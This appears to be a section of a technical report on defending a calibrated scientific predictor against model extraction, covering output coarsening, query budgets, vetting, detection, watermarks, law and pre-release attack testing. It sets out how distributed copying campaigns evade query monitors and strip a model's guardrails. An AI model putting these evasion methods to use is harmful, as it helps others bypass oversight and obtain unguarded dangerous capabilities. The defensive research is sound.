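An owner who coarsens the probability has to coarsen the explanation too. If the interface rounds the battery answer to 0.7 but still shows 0.8 for the stable film and 0.9 and 0.05 for the two pass rates, anyone can calculate the unrounded value, 0.73.

If every number in the explanation has two decimals, an inspector can confirm that the answer lies between 0.721 and 0.739. If the numbers are rounded to tenths (0.8, 0.9 and 0.1), the answer could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.83, and the inspector could miss a serious error in the predictor's reasoning. Since Scientist AI's explanations are mainly for auditing, an inspector probably needs at least two decimals. The owner could give inspectors the exact numbers and everybody else coarser ones.

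Oksuz and colleagues compare attempts to protect explanations with noise, which have had mixed results. One team built differential privacy into the program that generates counterfactuals. Ordinary counterfactuals noticeably improved a copier's copy of the model. The private ones brought its quality back towards what the copier could get without counterfactuals, while keeping some of their value for honest users. An owner could also return fewer or less varied counterfactuals, but that could make the advice harder to act on.

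In another study, perturbing feature attributions, which map the important parts of each image, changed the copied model's accuracy by only 0.49 points on images of house numbers and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. A visible alteration can still leave most of the structure needed to train a copy.

DeepLeak, a study of 15 explanation methods, measured how much explanations leak about which records a model was trained on. Clipping extreme values, masking parts of the explanation and adding noise reduced this leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. These results are more encouraging, but nobody has shown that the same measures prevent copying.

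Some reductions remove information that the copier can replace, such as the bin edges in the CUTPURSE experiments. Protecting one field also leaves the others open. The MemGuard defence alters probabilities to hide which records a model trained on, but an attack that also used explanations got around it, ranking a training record above one the model had not trained on about 87% to 89% of the time. Similarly, blurring the explanations can leave a model exposed if its owner still returns exact probabilities.

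### Altering answers for suspected copiers

All the measures so far affect every user. An owner could instead alter answers only for accounts that look like copiers. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (September 2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI advise American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copier gains less from it.

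The advisory concerns general language models, and a slightly worse paragraph from a chat assistant may do an innocent user little harm. But a scientist who receives a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.73 cannot tell that it is wrong, and might abandon a good additive or, if the number was the chance of a fire, approve a dangerous one. The owner would also be deliberately breaking a promise to users that the probabilities they receive are calibrated.

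False alarms are likely to outnumber real copiers unless the detector is very accurate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users are copying the model, and the detector flags nine of them along with 1% of the honest users. The owner would then send wrong probabilities to nine copiers and about 100 honest users. Copiers would make up most of the flagged users only if the detector wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.09% of honest users.

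Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, send wrong answers only to queries that look unlike the target's training data. This cut the accuracy of copied image classifiers by up to 40% and reduced accuracy for ordinary users by less than 0.5%. Ordinary users in their setting send familiar kinds of pictures, but researchers often consult a scientific predictor because their question is unfamiliar, so the method might flag the scientists who most need the predictor. As *DivQAT* describes the method, it treats a low prediction score as the sign of a strange query. A calibrated predictor also gives a low score when the evidence is divided, so a disputed question with a probability of 0.5 would look suspicious even if it were familiar.

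Altering answers can still make sense when the owner strongly suspects copying. Refusing service immediately tells a copier that the owner has noticed, and the copier can move to another account. The campaign that Anthropic alleged involved more than 24,000 accounts. A copier who receives altered answers may keep wasting time and queries on worthless data, and may pay for a training run before finding out. In the battery example, the training run alone cost $200,000.

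That advantage depends on the copier not noticing the altered answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in the same advisory that the companies they accuse already use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Most scientists run no such checks, so altered answers could deceive honest users more reliably than they deceive copiers. Copiers can also reword protected answers before training on them, although this may remove some of what they wanted to copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of defences for language models, includes copiers who do this.

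Explanations make it even harder to alter probabilities secretly. If the interface returned 0.55 instead of the model's actual output of 0.73 but left the explanation unchanged, anyone who added up the numbers in the explanation would get 0.73 and see the mismatch. To hide the change, the owner would have to falsify the explanation too, and an auditor could then no longer trust any explanation from the system without checking it.

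Open refusal avoids these problems. If the owner refuses a scientist by mistake, the scientist loses time but knows about the refusal and can appeal. Refusal also fits the Scientist AI design, which already returns "noprediction" when an answer would be too risky to release. The owner could also round a suspected account's probabilities to tenths, withhold explanations, and tell the user about both changes until someone has reviewed the case. The answers would be less useful to everyone, but they would still match the model's probabilities to within the stated rounding.

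For a calibrated predictor, refusing to answer or openly coarsening the output seems a better default than secretly altering answers. An owner who does alter them should first have a person review strong evidence of extraction, and should never alter probabilities that are used to prevent physical harm or to vet another AI system's actions. The owner should also record every altered answer, so that someone can send the correct numbers if the account turns out to belong to a scientist.

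## Query limits, vetted access and detection

A copier who reaches a daily cap or is refused access can return under another account. In the battery example, collecting a million text answers would take 1,000 days with one account, ten days with 100 accounts, and about an hour with 24,000. Limits therefore have to apply to the person or organisation behind the accounts.

### Disclosed campaigns

The figure of 24,000 comes from Anthropic itself, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of such attacks. In September, OpenAI reported a campaign targeting its models' hidden reasoning. According to ANI's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests fitting an extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against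 Distributed Model Extraction*, cites two more cases from a report Anthropic published the same month.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 in total |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 16,000 in two days | over 4,000 | about 2 a day |
| Anthropic, September 2026 (largest campaign) | over 151 million in three months | over 3,500 | about 480 a day |
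| Anthropic, September 2026 (relayed customer requests) | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | about 6 a day |

On average, even the busiest of these accounts stayed well below the battery predictor's daily cap. OpenAI's figure covers only the requests that matched the pattern, so the accounts behind it may have sent others. The company later found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped all of it by 28 July.

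These attributions come from the companies making the accusations. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases through other companies that had seen the same activity. OpenAI attributed a core group of its accounts to people associated with Moonshot AI, but said it was unclear whether a single actor was behind all of them. Moonshot denied in July, before OpenAI's claim, that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

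The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI went further, accusing six Chinese companies (the three above, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusation baseless and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

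The agencies advise companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription suggests, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a whole enterprise. An account sending two requests a day would show none of these signs. The agencies also recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, which is more likely to reveal a campaign spread across many such accounts.

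In November, OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the rate had risen markedly over the summer. OKDIARIO and 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) both report that when OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of linked accounts. These numbers show how many accounts OpenAI acts against, but not how much copying it prevents or how many honest users it shuts out. Anthropic says that new accounts replace banned ones, and that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A high number of bans may partly reflect how easy accounts are to replace.

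### Vetted access

A company that sells a chatbot to the public can't check every customer. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described a tradeoff between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. A restricted scientific predictor, by contrast, might have only 200 customers, most of them universities, hospitals and companies whose existence is easy to confirm. If each check takes a day, one person could do all 200 in less than a year. Even OpenAI vets users for the most sensitive part of its service, and Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its Astra model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

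For the predictor, each organisation would name a responsible scientist and say what it wants to predict. The owner would confirm the application with the organisation, using contact details found independently of the form. Everyone at the organisation would then share one query limit, whether they used the website, the API or a cloud reseller. The owner could also compare the queries with the stated purpose. If a battery laboratory started asking about protein folding, for example, the owner could ask why, since there may be a good reason.

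Academic status alone is weak evidence that a user is legitimate. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. A scientific predictor would have much the same kinds of user, and a university address doesn't show that the university approved the project.

Answers can also leak from honest users. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that model developers have bought logs of legitimate users' conversations through third-party services. Scientists may also publish thousands of predictions with a paper, and anyone can then train on them. The owner can restrict bulk publication by contract, but this makes the research harder to check.

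Vetting shuts out some applicants who deserve access, such as independent researchers, new companies, and scientists at institutions the owner can't easily verify. The owner could allow them a small number of queries that return rounded probabilities while it checks their applications.

### Setting a total budget

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a copy's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on computing power. The owner controls only the outputs. The natural starting point for a budget is N, the smallest number of queries with which any known attack produces a copy good enough to do harm, given the fields that the interface actually returns. The owner then allows for three other quantities:

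budget per organisation = (N/s − P)/g

Here s is a safety factor to allow for attacks better than the known ones, P is the number of answers already public, and g is the number of organisations that might pool their answers.

Suppose copying the battery predictor takes 100,000 answers that include probabilities and explanations. A safety factor of 5 reduces the total that can be released to 20,000. If 5,000 answers are published and three organisations pool theirs, each organisation gets (20,000 − 5,000)/3 = 5,000 queries. If the interface returned only text and a copy needed a million answers, each would get 65,000. Returning probabilities and explanations therefore cuts each honest organisation's query limit by more than nine tenths.

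The query budget has to last for the life of the model. If each organisation got 5,000 queries every month, three organisations would together make 180,000 in a year, more than the 100,000 needed for a copy. A new version of the model shouldn't automatically reset the count, because answers from the old version may still help someone copy the new one.

The choice of g is the weakest part of the calculation. Twenty organisations with 5,000 queries each would have the full 100,000, and all 200 would have a million. The budget protects the model only if the identity checks stop one copier from controlling twenty organisations or persuading them to share.

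Some honest users will need more queries than the limit allows. A laboratory that screens 2,000 recipes at three temperatures, for example, makes 6,000 queries. But if a text answer is a tenth as useful to a copier as a full one, the owner can count it as a tenth of a unit. The laboratory could then screen everything with text answers for 600 units and get full answers for the best 100 recipes for another 300. This assumes that text and full answers together reveal no more than the sum of what each reveals separately, which the owner would have to test.

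Budgets of this size are too small for interatomic potentials, since one simulation can take a million steps. The owner could instead run the simulation on its own computers and return only the quantity the chemist wants, such as a diffusion rate, without revealing the forces at each step.

Theory gives limited help in choosing N. *QUEEN* (2024) uses learning theory to relate the number of sensitive queries that a model answers honestly to the error of the best copy, so an owner can choose an acceptable error and calculate a limit from it. Such bounds tend to be loose for large networks, so the owner should put more weight on the results of attacks it has run itself. Adding noise to the answers does not justify a much higher limit either. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that, for some models, a copier can overcome randomised answers with only a logarithmic increase in the number of queries.

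### Detecting copying from the queries

An owner can also look for signs of extraction in a user's queries. *PRADA* (2018) measures how far each query lies from the user's earlier ones. It assumes these distances follow a normal distribution for honest users, and raises an alarm when a statistical test finds they don't. This method is suited to detecting attacks that start from a few real inputs and generate many altered versions of them.

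The paper also measured how many extra queries a copier needs to escape detection. Hiding the attack took three to ten useless queries for every useful one. Against a traffic-sign classifier, the copier needed 41,160 useless queries to hide 6,680 useful ones. If the interface had no limit on total queries, the copier would pay for the extra ones, but under a limit they would use up most of the allowance.

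*ES Attack* (2020) generated its pictures artificially, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 tested. The paper also found PRADA too slow for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that many defences assume honest queries resemble the training data. Adaptive misinformation relies on the same assumption, which makes it risky for scientists. Scientists also vary one factor at a time in regular steps, so their queries can resemble those of a copier looking for a model's thresholds.

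Khilar, an independent researcher, studied the harder problem of a campaign spread over many accounts that the owner can't link by payment or network data. The study used real conversations with a chatbot and added 50 colluding accounts, each sending about as many queries as an ordinary user. Detectors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. Khilar's most reliable detector looks for a group of accounts whose topics depart from normal traffic in the same direction. Khilar fixed its design and then ran it on 17 later weeks of data, with these results:

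| Traffic | Share of weeks with an alarm |
|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.9% |
| Campaign using a published set of mathematics questions | 100% |
| The same campaign, half hidden among ordinary questions | 57% |
| Campaign designed to be as hard to detect as possible | 4% |
| Honest test of the model from ten accounts | 100% |
| Honest test of the model from three accounts | 34% |

A false-alarm rate of 1.9% a week means about one false alarm a year. The rows for honest tests are more worrying, because a customer who checks the model on a standard set of questions looks just like someone copying it. The detector responds to coordinated changes of topic, whatever their purpose. Several groups of chemists screening the same class of additives might look alike too. Semafor reports that OpenAI treats the generation of large amounts of synthetic data as a warning sign, but a screening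 project also produces thousands of predictions.

The colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate. Three colluding organisations among 200 would be 1.5%, so an owner couldn't count on this kind of detector to make up for too large a query budget. Detection also fell from 98% to 32% of weeks when the campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to train the detector on normal traffic. Khilar recommends keeping a fixed record of older traffic for comparison.

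One of these limits applies to any detector that sees only the queries, however refined it is. Suppose that in one week in ten, a group of honest users behaves exactly as a campaign would, and the owner accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. Khilar shows that such a detector can then catch the campaign in at most 1%/10% = 10% of weeks. If a campaign forwards real users' questions, its queries may be indistinguishable from those of honest users.

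Avoiding detection seemed to make copying less effective. Khilar trained a small language model on the answers each campaign would have collected. After 3,000 queries, the easily detected campaign raised the model's score on a mathematics test by 10.4 points, while the best campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4. This result comes from one small model and one test, with answers taken from existing data sets instead of a live target.

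Identity checks make queries more useful for detecting extraction. When Khilar's method started with 30% of a campaign's accounts already identified, it found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, though in that test it was also given the campaign's size and used thresholds set with hindsight. An owner who has confirmed one fraudulent laboratory could search for others in the same way. Letting users register large screening runs in advance would reduce false accusations against honest heavy users, because a reviewer could compare an alarm with the registered plan.

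### Making queries more expensive

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making a user's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The puzzles get harder as the user's queries reveal more. To measure how much the queries reveal, the owner trains several models on separate parts of the training data and calculates the privacy lost by releasing their combined vote. The user still gets the original model's answer unchanged, so the defense doesn't affect calibration.

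It is hard to set a price that stops copiers but not scientists. Suppose each puzzle takes an hour on one processor core, at $0.02 an hour. Making 100,000 queries would add $2,000 to the copier's costs, only 1% of the $200,000 for training in the battery example. The laboratory with 6,000 queries would pay just $120 but wait 250 days on a single core, while a copier with a large cluster would face little delay.

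The paper also considers entropy as a measure of what a query reveals. Under this measure, a yes/no question requires the hardest puzzle when the probability is 0.5, so scientists would face the hardest puzzles on the open questions they most want to ask. A copier could also keep each account's puzzles easy by spreading the work over many accounts. Proof of work therefore needs the same identity checks as a budget, and with those in place a budget is simpler.

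### Watermarks

A watermark may provide evidence that a model was copied, but it doesn't prevent copying. The owner makes small changes to the model's answers according to a secret rule and later checks whether a suspected copy reproduces them.

Suppose the owner raises the returned probability by 0.02 for 500 statements that a suspect account asked about and lowers it by 0.02 for another 500. An unrelated model's answers would differ from the target's unmarked answers by about the same average amount in both groups. If its individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.006. A copy that had fully learned the marks would show a gap of 0.04, more than six standard errors. A copy that had learned only a quarter of the effect would show a gap of 0.01, which could easily be chance.

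The marks add just 0.0004 to the Brier score, but a shift of 0.02 would make a fire risk of 0.001 meaningless, so the owner would have to leave such answers unmarked. A full explanation would also expose the marks, as it would any other altered probability. The owner should tell users that the answers are marked and how large the marks can be, and keep only the marking rule secret.

The test requires access to the suspected copy, and a copier who uses it privately may never give anyone access. A match doesn't prove wrongdoing, because someone could have trained on marked answers that an honest scientist published.

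### Contracts and law

A contract can forbid copying even where intellectual property law does not. OpenAI's usage policy from 20 November 2026 prohibits using its outputs, including scores, rankings and corrections, to train competing models. The ban also applies to anyone who commissions such work or does it for someone else, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). Services that resell direct access to the models need OpenAI's approval in advance. The owner of a scientific predictor would want similar terms, because a ban on "training on outputs" might not clearly cover someone who used the predictor only to score a copy's predictions. But a contract doesn't normally bind a third party who gets the answers from a customer.

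*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that copying a model through distillation generally isn't theft under American law. Distillation doesn't copy the target's software code or, by itself, a patented method, and copyright doesn't protect outputs without enough human authorship. Trade secret law requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep information secret, which is hard to claim for answers that anyone with an account can get.

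Sokhansanj makes an exception for copiers who obtain non-public reasoning or the probabilities of individual tokens, though in July 2026 he saw no evidence that any had. Anthropic has since alleged that Moonshot recovered full reasoning traces from Claude, according to Tom's Hardware. An owner of a scientific predictor who gave detailed probabilities and explanations only to vetted users, under a duty of confidentiality, would probably have a better trade secret claim than a company selling them to the public, but courts have not yet settled the question.

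The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may offer a stronger case. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act, but Sokhansanj thinks that using false accounts or someone else's credentials to get around a block could violate it. Vetted access would help here too, because a copier who lied to pass an identity check has done more than break the terms.

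Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that companies' own defences can't deter copying, because copiers face almost no penalty, and calls for export restrictions followed by sanctions. It concedes that American prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China. Sokhansanj would rather target fraudulent access, and warns that new rights over model outputs could suppress legitimate competition. For an owner worried about dangerous uses, the more immediate problem is that any legal remedy usually comes after the model has been copied.

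## Testing the interface before release

The query budgets in the previous section depend on N, the number of answers a copier needs, and the owner of a new predictor can't get that number from published research. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of attacks on image classifiers, reports that results are hard to compare because researchers design and evaluate these attacks so differently. Oksuz and colleagues say the field still needs a benchmark that offers one model through several interfaces and keeps everything else the same. Until one exists, the owner has to find N by trying to copy the predictor before releasing it.

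The owner can test extraction more cheaply than an outsider because it pays only for the computing time its queries use. It can also compare each copy with the target's unrounded probabilities. But a successful test produces a working copy without the target's guardrail, so the owner should keep the copies as secure as the target and delete them after testing.

### Setting up the test

The owner first lists the output tiers (the versions of the interface it might offer), including the number of decimals in each. Each tier should add one field to the tier below it, so any difference between the two has only one possible cause. For the battery predictor, the tiers could be a text answer, a probability rounded to tenths (with finer steps near 0 and 1), the full probability, and the full probability with an explanation. The uncertainty split doesn't need its own tier here, because anyone can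 calculate it from the numbers in the explanation.

The description also has to cover what users can send. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that alters a language model's text to make it worse training material. Adding one input option and increasing the query budget removed nearly all the protection at every setting that kept the model useful. A test on an interface without that option would have missed this weakness.

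Next, the owner specifies the attack by choosing the copy's architecture, its starting model and data, and the method of selecting queries. The copy should start from the strongest open model and all the public battery data that an outsider could get. Repeating the test with less data is also useful, because a field can matter more to a copier who doesn't know what typical inputs look like. The owner then runs each attack on every tier, changing only the step that reads the extra field.

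The owner trains copies at several query budgets, for example 10,000, 30,000, 100,000, 300,000 and a million, and one baseline copy with no queries. With four tiers, five budgets and five repeats, testing each attack takes 100 copies. These would cost $3,000 at about $30 each, the cost of one of Amin and colleagues' small interatomic potentials, or $20 million at the battery example's $200,000 each. An owner facing the higher cost could compare the tiers using smaller copies and train full-size copies only at the budgets that decide the outcome.

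### Measuring the copies

Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each interface needs to reach the same fidelity. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) gives a definition that fits this comparison. An attack succeeds at (t, q) if the copy reaches a fidelity of at least t on a test set within q queries. For each tier, N is the smallest q that works for the chosen t, and the saving from an extra field is

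saving = 1 − N with the field / N without it

Suppose the target fidelity is 90%, and copies trained on full probabilities reach 88% with 300,000 queries and 93% with a million. N, the number of queries needed to reach the target, is somewhere in between, and the owner can train more copies to narrow it down. If repeated runs give different values of N, the cautious choice is the lowest.

Comparing the tiers at only one query budget can hide most of the difference between them. At a million queries, copies with and without explanations might reach 94% and 93%, even if explanations had let the copier reach 90% with a quarter of the queries. The ranking can also change with the budget. In Magara and colleagues' experiments, their own attack could do worse than the older one at 100 queries, because it used up to 55 of them to explore the inputs and locate boundaries. In the examples they plotted,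 it was ahead at 250 queries.

More queries can also make a copy less similar to the target. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tested four attacks on a language model with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. For two of them, the similarity between the copy's answers and the target's fell sharply at the largest budget. A copier can ignore some of the answers, so the extra ones don't protect the target. The owner should therefore plot the best result achieved at or below each budget.

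The chosen fidelity must be one a copy can reach. For example, Jagielski and colleagues' copies of a clothing classifier agreed with it on less than 94% of ordinary pictures. If its owner had set t at 95%, every tier would have looked safe at any budget. An owner can find the highest reachable fidelity by retraining the target from scratch and measuring how often the two versions agree.

The owner needs to measure the copy's calibration separately. If the target's probability p is right and the copy returns q, the copy's expected Brier score on that question is higher than the target's by (q − p)². For example, returning 0.95 instead of 0.73 adds 0.048. The owner can average these differences over the test questions to estimate the copy's added error without waiting for 1,000 charging cycles. Where real outcomes exist, the owner should use them to check both models, since the formula assumes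 that the target is right.

The restricted subject needs its own test set. For the battery predictor, the set might contain questions about what makes a cell catch fire. If these make up 2% of a general test, the copy's fidelity on them could rise from 50% to 95% and raise the average by only 0.9 points. Small test sets are noisy. At 90% fidelity, the standard error is 3 points with 100 questions and about 1 point with 1,000. On the breast cancer data in the CUTPURSE study, which had only 85 test cases, each disagreement lowered fidelity by 1.2 points. The owner should measure task accuracy on the restricted subject as well as fidelity, since accuracy matters more for misuse. The questions should come from unpublished measurements, so that they can't have been in an open model's training data.

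### Keeping the comparison fair

Magara and colleagues ran each version of an attack with the same starting inputs and random choices, changing only the part they wanted to test. This pairing keeps a lucky start from looking like an effect of the explanation. If all of an attack's queries are fixed in advance, the owner can collect every field once and train each copy on only some of them. Each tier needs a separate run when later queries depend on earlier answers.

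The copier in the lower tier must be allowed to build its own explanations, as CUTPURSE did with its bin edges. Otherwise the test will attribute to the explanation field information that the copier could have worked out without it.

The owner must also define a query. Oksuz and colleagues note that a single request for an explanation may run the model many times internally, and one answer can contain a long list of numbers. User limits apply to requests, so the test should count requests, but it should also record how many numbers each answer contains and how precise they are. If one request can hold 100 statements, it should count as 100 queries. Questions that the attacker sends and then discards also count, as they did in the CUTPURSE study. Libon and colleagues recommend keeping the number of queries separate from the number of different questions available to the copier. In their case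 study, the same defence appeared to reduce the copy's accuracy by 40% or by only a few percent when only the number of queries changed.

They also suggest that the attacker should get at least as many queries as an honest user would need. If a coarser output makes scientists send twice as many queries, an attacker can also send twice as many without standing out, so the test has to allow that many.

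Finally, the owner runs several attacks on each tier and takes N from the strongest. The owner should choose that attack using one set of questions and measure it on another, so that luck doesn't inflate the score.

### A worked decision

All the query counts in this table are invented. The safe total is the smaller query count divided by the same safety factor of 5 as before. The saving compares the smaller count in each row with the one in the row above. The Brier figures assume that the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

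| Each answer contains | Queries for 90% fidelity, all questions | Queries for 90% fidelity, fire questions | Saving in queries | Added to the honest user's Brier score | Safe total of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer | 1,000,000 | 1,300,000 | – | 0.083 | 200,000 |
| Probability in tenths | 500,000 | 700,000 | 50% | 0.0008 | 100,000 |
| Full probability | 400,000 | 550,000 | 20% | 0 | 80,000 |
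| Full probability and explanation | 100,000 | 40,000 | 90% | 0 | 8,000 |

Suppose the owner expects 2,000 members of the public to ask 30 questions each over the life of the model. The owner can't check who they are, so it has to assume that one copier might collect all 60,000 answers. It also wants to serve vetted organisations, and assumes that up to three of them might pool their answers with the public ones. Nobody has published any answers yet, because the interface hasn't been released.

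Rounded probabilities pass the test for the general public. The 60,000 answers would use 60% of that tier's safe total. Text answers would use only 30%, but they would worsen the public's Brier score by 0.083. Full probabilities would use 75% and improve the score by just 0.0008. The rounded probabilities already show rare fire risks because they have finer steps near 0 and 1.

The owner should reserve explanations for vetted users. Giving them to the public would release 60,000 explained answers, over seven times the safe total. If the public gets rounded probabilities, 40% of the safe total remains, which is 3,200 explained answers, or about 1,000 for each of the three organisations. If the public gets full probabilities, each organisation would get fewer than 700.

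The explanation doesn't change the probability, so the Brier score can't measure how useful the explanation is. To measure that, the owner could plant 100 errors in the predictor's reasoning and count how many of them inspectors find with and without the explanation. If inspectors found 70 with it and 20 without it, that would be a strong reason to give it to auditors.

To check whether rounded and explained answers reveal more in combination, the owner can train a copy on five times the planned mixture, which is 300,000 rounded answers and 15,000 explained ones. If that copy reaches 90% on either set of questions, the budgets are too large.

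### How the test can mislead

Testing with a weak attack overestimates N. Jagielski and colleagues showed that a copier who also learns from unlabelled pictures may need only a sixteenth as many queries as ordinary training does. If the owner of the battery predictor had overestimated N by a similar factor, the real N for explained answers could be 2,500 instead of 40,000. Three vetted organisations with 1,000 answers each would then have enough for a copy, despite the safety factor of 5.

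If a test finds that altering a model's text output protects it well, the owner should first suspect that the attack used in the test was too weak. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, 2025) reports attacks that often match or beat earlier ones while assuming a less capable attacker. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of defences that change a language model's output and found that most gave limited protection even against the simplest attacker. In their case study, Libon and colleagues recovered much of the copy's lost accuracy by cleaning up the answers they had already collected, without making any more queries.

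An average can also rank the attacks wrongly. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compared six attacks on one language model, with 1,000 queries each. Three of them show the problem:

| Attack | Average accuracy over six tests | General knowledge | Maths word problems | Similarity to the target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD (trains against a discriminator) | 55.8% | 35.1% | 86.1% | 0.148 |
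| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 63.4% | 77.5% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 58.5% | 84.1% | 0.349 |

GAD had the lowest average of all six attacks but the highest score on maths problems, though only by about a point. An owner who was worried about maths but looked only at the average would have dismissed the most successful attack on maths problems. Model Leeching came close to the best average accuracy, yet its answers were the least like the target's. An average can also make a copy look better than it is. A copy of the battery predictor could score 95% overall because most of the questions are easy, and still be almost useless for predicting fires. The benchmark doesn't measure how well the copies are calibrated.

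The choice of starting model can distort the result in two ways. If the owner starts from a strong open model without a zero-query baseline, they would attribute to the interface capabilities that the model already had. If they start from a weak model, they may conclude that copying takes 400,000 queries when someone with a better model would need far fewer. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* found that attackers who already had plenty of relevant data gained little from extra queries on other kinds of data. If an open model passes the 90% mark before its first query, N is zero and no choice of output fields will prevent attackers from getting that capability. The owner would then have to check whether the target has any dangerous capabilities that the open model lacks, and test for those instead.

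Attacks will also improve after the test, and a copier can keep old answers until they do. Suppose the three organisations have received 3,000 explained answers when someone publishes a method that cuts N from 40,000 to 10,000. The safe total drops from 8,000 to 2,000, so the owner has already released too many and can't take them back, even if it stops giving out explanations.

### When to repeat it

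Libon and colleagues recommend testing a defence again whenever the interface changes, even for small changes such as another decimal place, a new kind of explanation or an extra input option. A new version of the target needs a new test even if the interface stays the same, because Oliynyk found that attackers can make higher-fidelity copies of better targets.

Events outside the owner's control can also make the result out of date, most importantly a stronger open model, a better attack or a large release of public data in the same field. An owner could check for these every three months and repeat the test at least once a year. If the target hasn't changed, the owner can reuse most of the answers from the first test, so a repeat may cost little more than training the new copies. If the new N is lower, the owner should compare it with the number of answers already given out before deciding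 whether to lower the budgets or withdraw a field.
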